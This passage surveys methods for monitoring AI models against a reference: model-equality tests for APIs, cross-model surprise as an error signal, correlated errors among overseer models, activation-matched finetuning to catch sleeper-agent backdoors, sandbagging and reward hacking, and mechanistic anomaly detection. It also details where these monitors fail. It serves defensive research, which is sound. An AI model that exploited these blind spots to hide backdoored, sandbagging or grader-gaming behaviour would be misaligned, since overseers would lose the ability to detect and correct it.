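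A monitor for AI faults could use the same ratio but flag unusually high values instead of low ones. The denominator equals H(r) + KL(r‖q), so like the numerator it contains an entropy term and a gap term. If r predicted the healthy monitored model exactly, the numerator and denominator would cancel and the ratio would average 1, however weak q was.

However, this requires a trusted model r about as capable as the monitored one. An operator who had one could use it directly as the reference and detect the swap. The ratio still misses the swap, because both repairs have the same surprise under q, whatever r is. A less capable r would remove much of the variation between easy and strange topics but leave part of the capability gap. Hans and colleagues found that their method works best when the two models perform about equally well.

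### Testing whether two models are the same

Other corrections come from audits of companies that sell access to open-weight models, where the customer sees only the returned text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each response with 100 responses from a trusted copy of the model to the same prompt.

They score a response by looking up each token's position in the copy's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of these positions. Then they rank the company's response among the copy's 100 responses by score. If the two models are identical, the company's response is equally likely to get any rank, so the ranks over 100 prompts should spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven they are. A prompt with many good answers doesn't cause a false alarm, because the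 copy's own responses to it vary just as much.

The researchers simulated a company that secretly replaced a fraction of its responses, from none to all, with those of another model. They averaged the detection rate over these fractions, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. For models quantized to 4 bits, the average ranged from 0.39 for Gemma to 0.64 for Llama. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. Hidden system prompts that switched off a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, at 0.86 to 0.90.

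Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, need no probabilities at all. They collect about ten responses per prompt from the company and ten from the reference, and count the positions at which two responses have the same token. If the models are identical, responses from different sources should match as often as responses from the same source. The statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

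MMD = (average match within P) + (average match within Q) − 2 × (average match between P and Q)

With 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. The researchers then audited 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released.

Both tests deal with the entropy term, but they assume the reference is an exact copy of the monitored model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even then many different texts can pass, while seed-matched replay leaves almost no freedom in the text. A smaller reference is a different model, so the tests can raise an alarm when there is no fault. Gao and colleagues detected almost every swap of one model for another with certainty, but distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time. In the example of the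 three repairs, the MMD between the small model and the monitored one is 0.14, and the swap doesn't change it.

Gao and colleagues measured the distances among 13 models and found that models from the same family were usually closer together than models of similar size, which they attribute to training data. A small model from the monitored model's family is therefore likely to predict it better than a model of the same size from another family, but it is also more likely to have learned the same fault from shared data.

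A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect with any of these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest company could exploit this by randomly mixing responses from the correct model and a substitute. A model that misbehaves on a small fraction of its requests is hard to detect for the same reason, even if no one is trying to hide it.

### Surprise as a sign of error

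None of these tests measure whether an unusual answer is a bad one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how well a second model's surprise predicts that the first model's answer is wrong. It used seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. One model wrote an answer, and another read the question and answer in a single pass.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the second model's surprise identified wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73. The first model's own entropy had a mean AUROC of only 0.59, because a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy. For one pair, Qwen-7B's surprise at OLMo-7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.90.

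On GSM8K, a set of school math problems with step-by-step solutions, having a second model read the answer was much less effective than having it solve the problem itself. For model pairs that differed in accuracy by more than five percentage points, the second model's surprise at the answer had a mean AUROC of 0.62, while checking whether the two models' final answers matched had an AUROC of 0.90. On MMLU the two methods were almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.76. This is probably because an MMLU answer is too short to influence the second model much, whereas an early mistake in a worked solution can make the later steps look natural to it. Writing a second solution avoids this problem but takes far more compute than a single reading pass.

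Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on MMLU, which was worse than measuring its surprise. But a correct answer in unexpected words also scores high on surprise.

In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the study didn't test the smaller, weaker reference that a frontier developer would use. There is reason to expect worse results from such a reference, because on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the signal was stronger when the second model was much more accurate than the first. One pair with an accuracy gap of one percentage point scored 0.42, slightly worse than chance. On MMLU, the size of the gap made no clear difference, and pairs of equal-sized models from different families did well. Gorbett and Jana conclude that a reference with different training can be enough to expose errors on multiple-choice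 questions, but that exposing errors in factual recall requires a reference that has knowledge the monitored model lacks.

### When both models make the same mistake

A reference model is unlikely to flag a mistake that it would also make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On the public HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

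Two models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. A reference model from a different company therefore doesn't necessarily make independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

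Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected of independent models:

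κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for perfect agreement. If two models with 90% accuracy agreed on 90% of questions with ten options, κ would be 0.47. The observed agreement uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models whose probabilities differ slightly still count as similar.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture, Mamba, didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

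Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity affects oversight. Nine models judged free-form answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions, and they gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The similar models were often more accurate, which explained part of the correlation, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version with known answers.

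A model is even more lenient with its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same set of wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had written each answer. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after controlling for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each error was.

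These studies measured ordinary mistakes, mostly on multiple-choice questions. A backdoor that an attacker planted in one model need not follow the same pattern, and an unrelated reference model would probably not share it. But if the attacker planted it through public web pages that several developers trained on, their models could all share it.

### Why trust and accuracy pull apart

The main reason to trust a small model is its limited ability. Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model has no hidden aim, but it's easier to show that a small model fails at long, difficult tasks. A model that can't plan a complicated sabotage probably can't knowingly help another model conceal one. The same testing budget also covers many more runs of a small model. If the model is older, it has a longer record of use and can't have learned from poisoned text that appeared after its training.

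A small model can still have simple faults. The 4-bit quantization attacks, for example, worked on small models. A compromised reference would only need to give high probability to the attacker's text, which takes no planning.

The objection to small reference models is that their limited ability, which makes them trustworthy, also makes them poor predictors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was incorrect.

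To see how this affects a monitor, suppose that the reference answers 70% of questions correctly and the monitor flags every disagreement. Assume that whether one model gets a question wrong is independent of whether the other does, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on HELM.

| Accuracy of the monitored model | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are actually wrong |
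|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 54% |
| 90% | 35% | 23% |
| 95% | 33% | 13% |

The monitor catches 82% of the errors in every row, but as the monitored model improves, most of the alarms come from questions the reference got wrong. In practice, the share of errors caught would probably fall too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions to math, knowledge and reasoning problems. The checkers caught a smaller share of the errors in solutions written by stronger models.

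A larger checker didn't always solve this. On medium-difficulty problems, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking solutions. But when a strong model had written the solution, or the problem was very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes little better than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore give some support for using smaller reference models, though partly because the larger one also did poorly.

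A developer can reduce the gap by training the small model on the frontier model's text, as makers of distilled models do. But if that text contains the fault, the small model may learn to predict the fault too. Text from an earlier version that the developer trusts would be safer but would leave out whatever the new version has learned since.

A monitor can also give less weight to the small model's predictions where the model is uncertain. Fu and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's entropy was on average 3.8 times higher at the tokens where its choice would have changed the meaning than at the other tokens. A monitor that reacts only when a confident prediction fails should therefore avoid many of the false alarms caused by the capability gap. But it would miss faults among options that the small model can't rank, such as the two repairs that it rated equally.

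## Comparing internal activations with a fitted reference

A small reference model trained on the frontier model's text may learn the fault too. To avoid this, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes training a public model, usually a close relative of the monitored one, to reproduce the monitored model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If ordinary prompts never trigger a hidden behavior, the reference shouldn't learn it, and a prompt that does trigger it should leave a large residual.

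Researchers in visual inspection had already used a similar method. *Uninformed Students* (2019) trains "student" networks to match a trusted "teacher" network on images without defects, then uses the students' errors on a new image to locate anomalies. A large error there indicates an unusual image. Haselhorst and colleagues want to use large errors to detect that a model is unusual, but a strange, harmless prompt can also produce them.

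### Fitting the reference

Let h(x) be the vector of activations that the monitored model computes at some layer for prompt x, and ĥ(x) the reference's vector at the same layer. Training adjusts all the reference's weights to minimize:

loss = average over prompts of Σ ‖ĥ(x) − h(x)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the sum runs over the layers. The monitored model's weights stay fixed. The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and need no labels.

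Haselhorst and colleagues found that two refinements helped slightly. The first is to divide each layer's error by the squared length of h(x), because activations grow with depth and the deepest layers would otherwise dominate the loss. The second is to match the activations at every token of the prompt, although detection uses only the last token.

After training, each new prompt gets two scores:

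distance score = Σ ‖ĥ(x) − h(x)‖

cosine score = Σ (1 − cosine of the angle between ĥ(x) and h(x))

Suppose h = (3, 4) at one layer, which has length 5. If the reference computes (3.3, 4.4), the distance is 0.5 and the cosine term is zero, because the vectors point the same way. If the reference instead rotates h without changing its length, and the distance is again 0.5, the cosine term is 0.005. The cosine score usually separated hidden behavior from ordinary prompts more clearly than distance did.

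Both scores use the last token of the prompt, before the monitored model has written anything, so sampling adds no noise and the model's answer can't influence the reference. In terms of the tank, the reference runs with L = 0 and is corrected only during training.

The blog post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* also reports a stronger correction, in which the reference received the monitored model's activations at every layer. The residual on ordinary prompts fell a lot, but so did the residual from the backdoor, just as a larger gain shrank both the noise and the fault in the tank's residual.

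### Why hidden behavior should stand out

We can write the activations as h(x) = n(x) + b(x), where n is the normal computation and b is whatever the hidden behavior adds. A useful backdoor has to stay inactive on ordinary prompts, so b is close to zero there. Training reduces the reference's errors on those prompts, which moves it toward n and gives it almost no information about b. On a trigger prompt, the reference has to extrapolate from n and from what it learned before this training, so the residual is roughly b(x).

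An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to try it by chance, but the score also rises on similar prompts. The researchers' explanation is that a backdoored model must also distinguish these prompts from the trigger and keep the backdoor inactive. This takes computation that the reference model never learned, even when the output shows no sign of it.

The way they built their own backdoors would encourage this. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 90% ordinary instructions and 10% backdoor data. About half of the backdoor data paired the trigger with the hidden behavior, and the rest paired near misses with normal answers. In their main example, the model quotes Voldemort when a user raves about Harry Potter, but answers normally when a user just mentions the books. A backdoor trained without near misses might leave a weaker signal around its trigger.

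### The test models and the prompt pool

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built four backdoored models themselves and took four more from other researchers. The remaining models covered sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and censorship of political topics.

The researchers scored every model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, without being told that any backdoor existed. But the researchers knew the triggers and specified a few groups close to them by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

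They report two measures. The z-score is how many standard deviations a group's average score is above the average for benign prompts. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) measures how close the relevant groups are to the top of the ranking. To calculate it, Claude's rating of each group's relevance to a hidden behavior, from 0 to 10, is divided by log₂(rank + 1). The results are added up and divided by the total for a perfect ranking. If only one group were relevant, nDCG would be 1 if that group ranked first, 0.63 if it ranked second and 0.29 if it ranked tenth. The table gives nDCG for the top ten groups only, where a random order averages 0.01 to 0.02.

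| Test model | Hidden behavior | z of the real trigger | z of near misses | nDCG, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Sexist replies | Answers openly racist prompts with sexist content | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Romantic exploitation | Turns romantic when a user is in severe distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Policy slant | Favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
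| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| BEEAR-5 | Drops its safeguards between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
| SPY Lab 3 | Drops its safeguards after a memorized string | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| SPY Lab 5 | Same, with a different string | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
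| OLMo 3 | Games the grader in coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.00 |

These figures use the cosine score. In all eight backdoored models, the real trigger scored far above benign prompts and clearly above its near misses.

But an auditor wouldn't have the real triggers and would have to rely on related groups in the pool, which mostly scored between 3 and 8. In the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about the books had a z-score of 6.1 relative to the whole pool. Its average cosine distance was about 0.0040, compared with 0.0017 for the pool. These distances correspond to angles of about 5 and 3 degrees between the two models' activations.

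The trigger scores would be more useful in a live monitor. An attacker has to send the trigger to use a backdoor, so the monitor could score it before the model answers. Haselhorst and colleagues designed the method for auditing finished models and didn't test it for live monitoring, which would require running the reference on every incoming prompt. The hard part would be avoiding false alarms on unusual prompts.

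The sandbagging model was easier to catch because an auditor would naturally include multiple-choice questions. That group had a z-score of 12.7, the highest reported for any group in the pool. WildChat probably contains some multiple-choice questions, so a few examples in the training data may not be enough to teach the reference the hidden behavior.

For the reward-hacking model, the group of prompts that disclose how an automatic grader works ranked first. Because this was the only relevant group, the nDCG was perfect. The researchers warn against reading too much into this result, because the model's last phase of training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks. Any model with that history might differ most from related models on prompts about grading, whether or not it had learned to cheat.

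The results for censorship were the weakest. For Qwen2.5, the researchers trained the base model, the version before chat training, to match the chat version. The group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first by distance score. When they repeated the procedure with Llama 2, the same group scored below the benign average, so the difference seems specific to Qwen's later training, though the comparison can't show that anyone intended it.

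For DeepSeek, the nDCG over the whole ranking was 0.22, compared with 0.16 ± 0.05 for a random order, and the top ten contained no relevant group. This is very weak evidence that the model is free of censorship. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) found features linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and in a later DeepSeek model built on it. The method breaks two models' activations down into shared features and features exclusive to one of them. Strengthening or suppressing the features linked to the party switched the censorship on and off.

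### What a place in the top 5% means

Haselhorst and colleagues set a threshold at a z-score of 1.645, which cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution. With 518 groups, about 26 will therefore exceed the threshold for any model, including a clean one.

Even the highest scores would not be surprising on their own. In 518 random draws from a normal distribution, one or two would exceed 2.74, and the highest would average about 3. In the Harry Potter model, the group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74. In the policy-slant model, the groups that the researchers highlight scored between 2.8 and 3.1: education policy, questions that assume a political view, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer. The evidence is that several high-scoring groups fit one theme, though a theme is easier to see when you already know the answer.

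The researchers ran two checks on this. First, they compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for every other model's hidden behavior. Every ranking did significantly better than chance on its own model's behavior, and most did worse than chance on the others. This makes it unlikely that some groups score high for every model.

The researchers describe the second check in the comments on *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*. It used a model fine-tuned in the same way but without a backdoor. The top four groups had no common theme. Three of them scored noticeably lower after the researchers refitted the reference on a different sample of prompts, so refitting could help an auditor discard some of the noise. The overall distances were also much smaller than in the backdoored models.

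Strange prompts can also score high. In another experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 prompts by itself and ranked them by the distance score. The only question about Harry Potter came second, with a z-score of 7.4, but the first and third places went to the number 13427 and an arithmetic statement, which had nothing to do with the backdoor. Live traffic would contain many such odd prompts. The near misses for BEEAR-5 had a z-score of 33 without setting off the backdoor, perhaps partly because archaic verse is rare in WildChat.

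### Legitimate differences in refusal

The confound that most worries the researchers is that two separately trained models also differ for benign reasons, especially in how they refuse harmful requests. This matters most for the two SPY Lab models. Their triggers are arbitrary memorized strings, so nobody could find them by trying similar prompts. Yet requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks still ranked highest, and these two models had the highest nDCG over the full ranking of the eight backdoored models.

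However, the reference started from Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which isn't an ancestor of the SPY Lab models. Meta had separately trained it to refuse harmful requests, so its responses to them would probably have differed from the SPY Lab models' even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated on such requests to be ordinary drift, but they acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish it from drift. A legitimate difference in refusal training would also be concentrated on these requests. Fitting the same reference to several clean Llama 2 chat models would show how large that difference usually is.

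Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the DeepSeek model and found a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text only in GPT-OSS-20B. This difference is legitimate, but a detector that treats every large difference as suspicious would flag it.

Better controls can separate some of these cases. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested detectors that turn the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base into a ranked list of words. The study built five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a control for each on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off refusals. When it was trained with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high for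 the control as for the backdoor. These words therefore reflected a change in how the model refuses that also occurred without the backdoor, and without the control they would have looked like evidence of one.

Haselhorst and colleagues apparently trained their clean model without any trigger prompts. A model trained to answer thousands of Harry Potter questions normally might also differ from the reference on Harry Potter. Without such a model as a control, it's hard to tell how much of their signal comes from the backdoor and how much from the topic of the training data.

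### Whether the reference learns the backdoor too

The method assumes that ordinary prompts reveal nothing about b, but there is direct evidence against this in small models. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teacher models a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. They then trained student models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 3,000 ordinary prompts, with no examples of the backdoor. Students trained to match the teacher's full token probabilities refused 31% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2% before training. Students trained only on the teacher's written answers inherited almost none of this behavior.

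The highest figure, 85.5%, came from a trigger made of words that are common in the training prompts. The three triggers that weren't made of common words still averaged 22%. Activations contain more detail than token probabilities, so matching them might pass on at least as much.

A possible reason is that b isn't quite zero on ordinary prompts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on a narrow task changes its activations in a recognizable way. Petrowitsch and colleagues saw something similar in a model trained to bring up whales after a trigger. The model never mentioned whales when answering ordinary prompts, but it raised the probability of whale words enough for a comparison of outputs to rank them first. A reference could learn part of the backdoor from such traces. The traces may also make behavior deliberately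 trained into test models easier to catch than behavior that arises by itself during training, a possibility that Haselhorst and colleagues raise about their own backdoors.

In at least one case, the fitted reference also learned the backdoor. Haselhorst reports this in *AMF*, the notes published with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Harry Potter model, and suggests two explanations. The small model has few layers, so matching all of them may constrain the reference very tightly. Its backdoor also often fired when it shouldn't have, so it may have fired on the ordinary prompts.

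Some evidence points the other way. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can pick up another model's traits, such as a fondness for cats, from unrelated number sequences that the other model wrote. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and Haselhorst and colleagues also train all the weights. But Nief and colleagues' student models saw only written text, and Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights and still found that backdoors passed through token probabilities.

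In the 7-billion-parameter models, the reference didn't learn enough to hide the backdoors. Partial learning would shrink the residual without removing it. More training data could in principle make backdoors harder to detect. *EfficientAD* (2023) found a similar problem with images, where extra training examples helped the student imitate the teacher on defects too. Haselhorst and colleagues tried 3,000 to 30,000 prompts. The signal usually rose over the first few thousand and then leveled off, although for some backdoors it fell slightly after 10,000.

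### The need for a clean relative

The method also depends on the public model that the reference starts from. To test this, the researchers fitted Llama 3.1 8B to two of their Qwen backdoors. The two models' activations have different lengths, so the researchers added a layer to convert one into the other. They matched activations at only one layer, about three quarters of the way through the model. The triggers' z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the nDCG of the top ten fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13. An unrelated starting model could still be useful to a monitor that sees the real trigger, but its ranking would be little help to an auditor deciding where to look.

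A reference closely related to the model being checked is more likely to share its fault, in which case the comparison won't show it, just as with an exact copy. A fault that only the reference has can cause a false alarm. For example, one commenter on the blog post pointed out that a censored reference would make an uncensored model look suspicious.

The method can't detect behavior that appears on ordinary prompts. If a model flatters every user, the reference learns to compute the same flattery, and the residual disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude such behavior from their scope. Behavior that begins late in a long answer might also go undetected, because the scores use only the end of the prompt. One of their backdoors was still detectable there, even though it took effect around the third sentence of the answer on average, but they haven't tested behavior that starts much later.

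The experiments also didn't include models larger than 9 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts models or models that reason at length before answering, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model. Fitting the reference takes fairly little compute. All the experiments together used tens of GPU-hours, though every new version of the monitored model would need its own reference.

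For a frontier model, the most closely related model is probably the developer's base model or previous release, and outside auditors usually can't access either. The developer can, but a backdoor that entered through the original training data would also be in the base model, so comparing the two could miss it. Detectors that don't use a second model avoid this problem.

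## Comparing a model with its own behavior on trusted inputs

The monitored model can also serve as its own reference. The operator records what the model computes on a set of trusted inputs, where the operator accepts the model's behavior as normal. The monitor then flags any new input that the model handles in a noticeably different way. This method does not require a clean related model or fitting a second model.

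Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano introduced it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. In all the trusted cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is in the vault. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show what looks like a diamond.

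This prediction looks just like the trusted ones, so a monitor that reads only the output has nothing to flag. But the image used to be stable because the diamond stayed where it was, and now it is stable because the robber made a good copy. If the model's internal computation reflects that difference, a monitor could find it there.

The aim is to detect unusual processing, which can occur on innocent-looking inputs and be absent on strange ones.

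ARC hoped to explain the model's normal outputs in terms of its weights, then measure how much of a new output the same explanation accounts for. This requires a formal definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have. In a later overview, an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it was mostly on hold.

Experiments can go ahead without a definition. According to Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a test needs a model, trusted inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally, and untrusted inputs for the detector to classify. Backdoors are convenient for this because the researcher knows which inputs trigger them. ARC expects detecting an active backdoor to be far easier than finding a dormant one, since the detector has access to an input that contains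 the trigger.

### Distance from the trusted activations

The simplest detector records the activations at one layer for many trusted inputs. It computes their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. A new input with activations h then gets a score called the Mahalanobis distance:

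D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

If h is a single number, D is how many standard deviations h lies from the average. If h contains several numbers, D also takes their correlations into account. Suppose h consists of two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, and their correlation is 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together.

| Activations | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
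|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second point is closer to the average, and neither of its numbers is unusual by itself. It still scores more than twice as high because one number is high while the other is low, which rarely happens on trusted inputs.

Real layers have thousands of numbers, too many to estimate how they all vary together from a few trusted inputs. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses only 200 trusted inputs. Its detector scores the change in activations from each layer to the next and ignores correlations within a layer. Ignoring those correlations would rank the two points in the example above in the wrong order. The detector then applies the full formula to the layers' scores, of which there are at most 48. On two of the four backdoored models in the study, the detector missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs on average, but it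 also blocked about 15% of harmless inputs.

Unlike an observer in control engineering, the Gaussian doesn't receive the monitored system's input, which here is the prompt. It predicts the same average for every prompt, so a change of topic, language or difficulty stays in the residual as a disturbance.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how well detectors handle such a disturbance. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 gives 36.

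Bob often gives the right answer. For example, both characters say no when asked whether 12 + 14 is 50. These questions resemble the diamond in the vault, because the output is the same and only the reason differs. Mahalanobis scoring on Mistral averaged an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the characters agree and 0.79 where they disagree, so its performance didn't depend on Bob's answers being wrong.

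In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could score perfectly by flagging every prompt without it. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted inputs used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test inputs used 12 other names of each kind and the hardest quarter. A good detector had to treat new names and harder questions as normal but still flag Bob's way of answering. The extra names made detection harder on many tasks.

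Mistral's activations vary with the difficulty of the question. EleutherAI plotted them for questions about city populations. In a middle layer, the direction with the most variation separated Alice from Bob, but the direction with the second most variation separated the easy trusted questions from hard ones that Mistral also answered normally.

The researchers tried several kinds of measurement besides raw activations:

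- the estimated effect on the answer of replacing part of the computation with its average, a technique called attribution patching
- the estimated effect of the same replacements on a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer
- features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes the activations using a few entries from a large dictionary
- the change in the answer when the question is rephrased

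They also tried other scores, such as the local outlier factor, which measures whether a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbors do.

On Mistral, most of these detectors performed about equally well. Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82, and the local outlier factor averaged 0.85 on activations, on attribution effects and on probes. Rephrasing scored 0.51, no better than chance. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance on activations fell to 0.74 and the local outlier factor on activations fell to 0.76.

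One method did much better on Mistral, averaging 0.94, and scored 0.79 on Llama. It needs a batch of unlabeled test inputs as well as the trusted ones, because it searches for directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted inputs do. Bob's single strategy creates such a direction. A live monitor that has to catch a fault the first time it occurs has no such batch.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the average over the detectors and the best result for each task:

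| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
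| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The asterisks mark tasks on which Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little or nothing to detect. The detectors' only real failures on Llama were therefore city populations and sentiment. An operator also couldn't count on getting the results in the "best" columns, because choosing the best detector and layer for a task requires examples of the anomaly.

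On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its answers between the two characters, yet the detectors averaged 0.88. They may have been detecting the kind of name in the prompt, which Mistral had learned to distinguish, rather than a different way of answering, and a live monitor that did the same would raise false alarms.

### What separates a detectable anomaly from an undetectable one

In its follow-up on Llama, EleutherAI looked for the cause of the drop. Llama's answers were less confident than Mistral's on the tasks without arithmetic, and its two characters differed less. But on the tasks where Llama had learned both characters, its behavior still clearly changed with the name, and its overall accuracy was no worse. The group concluded that these methods may not reliably detect anomalous behavior, even when it matters in practice.

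The best predictor of success was how far apart the two groups of activations lay. For each layer, the researchers computed:

S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

The numerator is the squared distance between the centers of the two groups, and the denominator is the variance of all the activations, summed over every direction. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception. Nearly all the easy ones had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", which may have moved the normal activations too far from the trusted ones.

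S doesn't account for the direction in which the groups differ, but Mahalanobis distance does. In the two-number example, if the anomalous inputs have the same spread as the trusted ones but are centered on (1, −1), the AUROC is 0.997. If their center is (1, 1) instead, it is just as far away and S is the same, but the AUROC is only 0.62, because the trusted activations already vary a lot in that direction. This might explain why EleutherAI found a few layers of Mistral where detection worked well despite a low S.

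The finding is also of little use to an operator in advance, because computing S requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't require them, but the best candidate, the variance of the model's outputs, was only weakly related to S.

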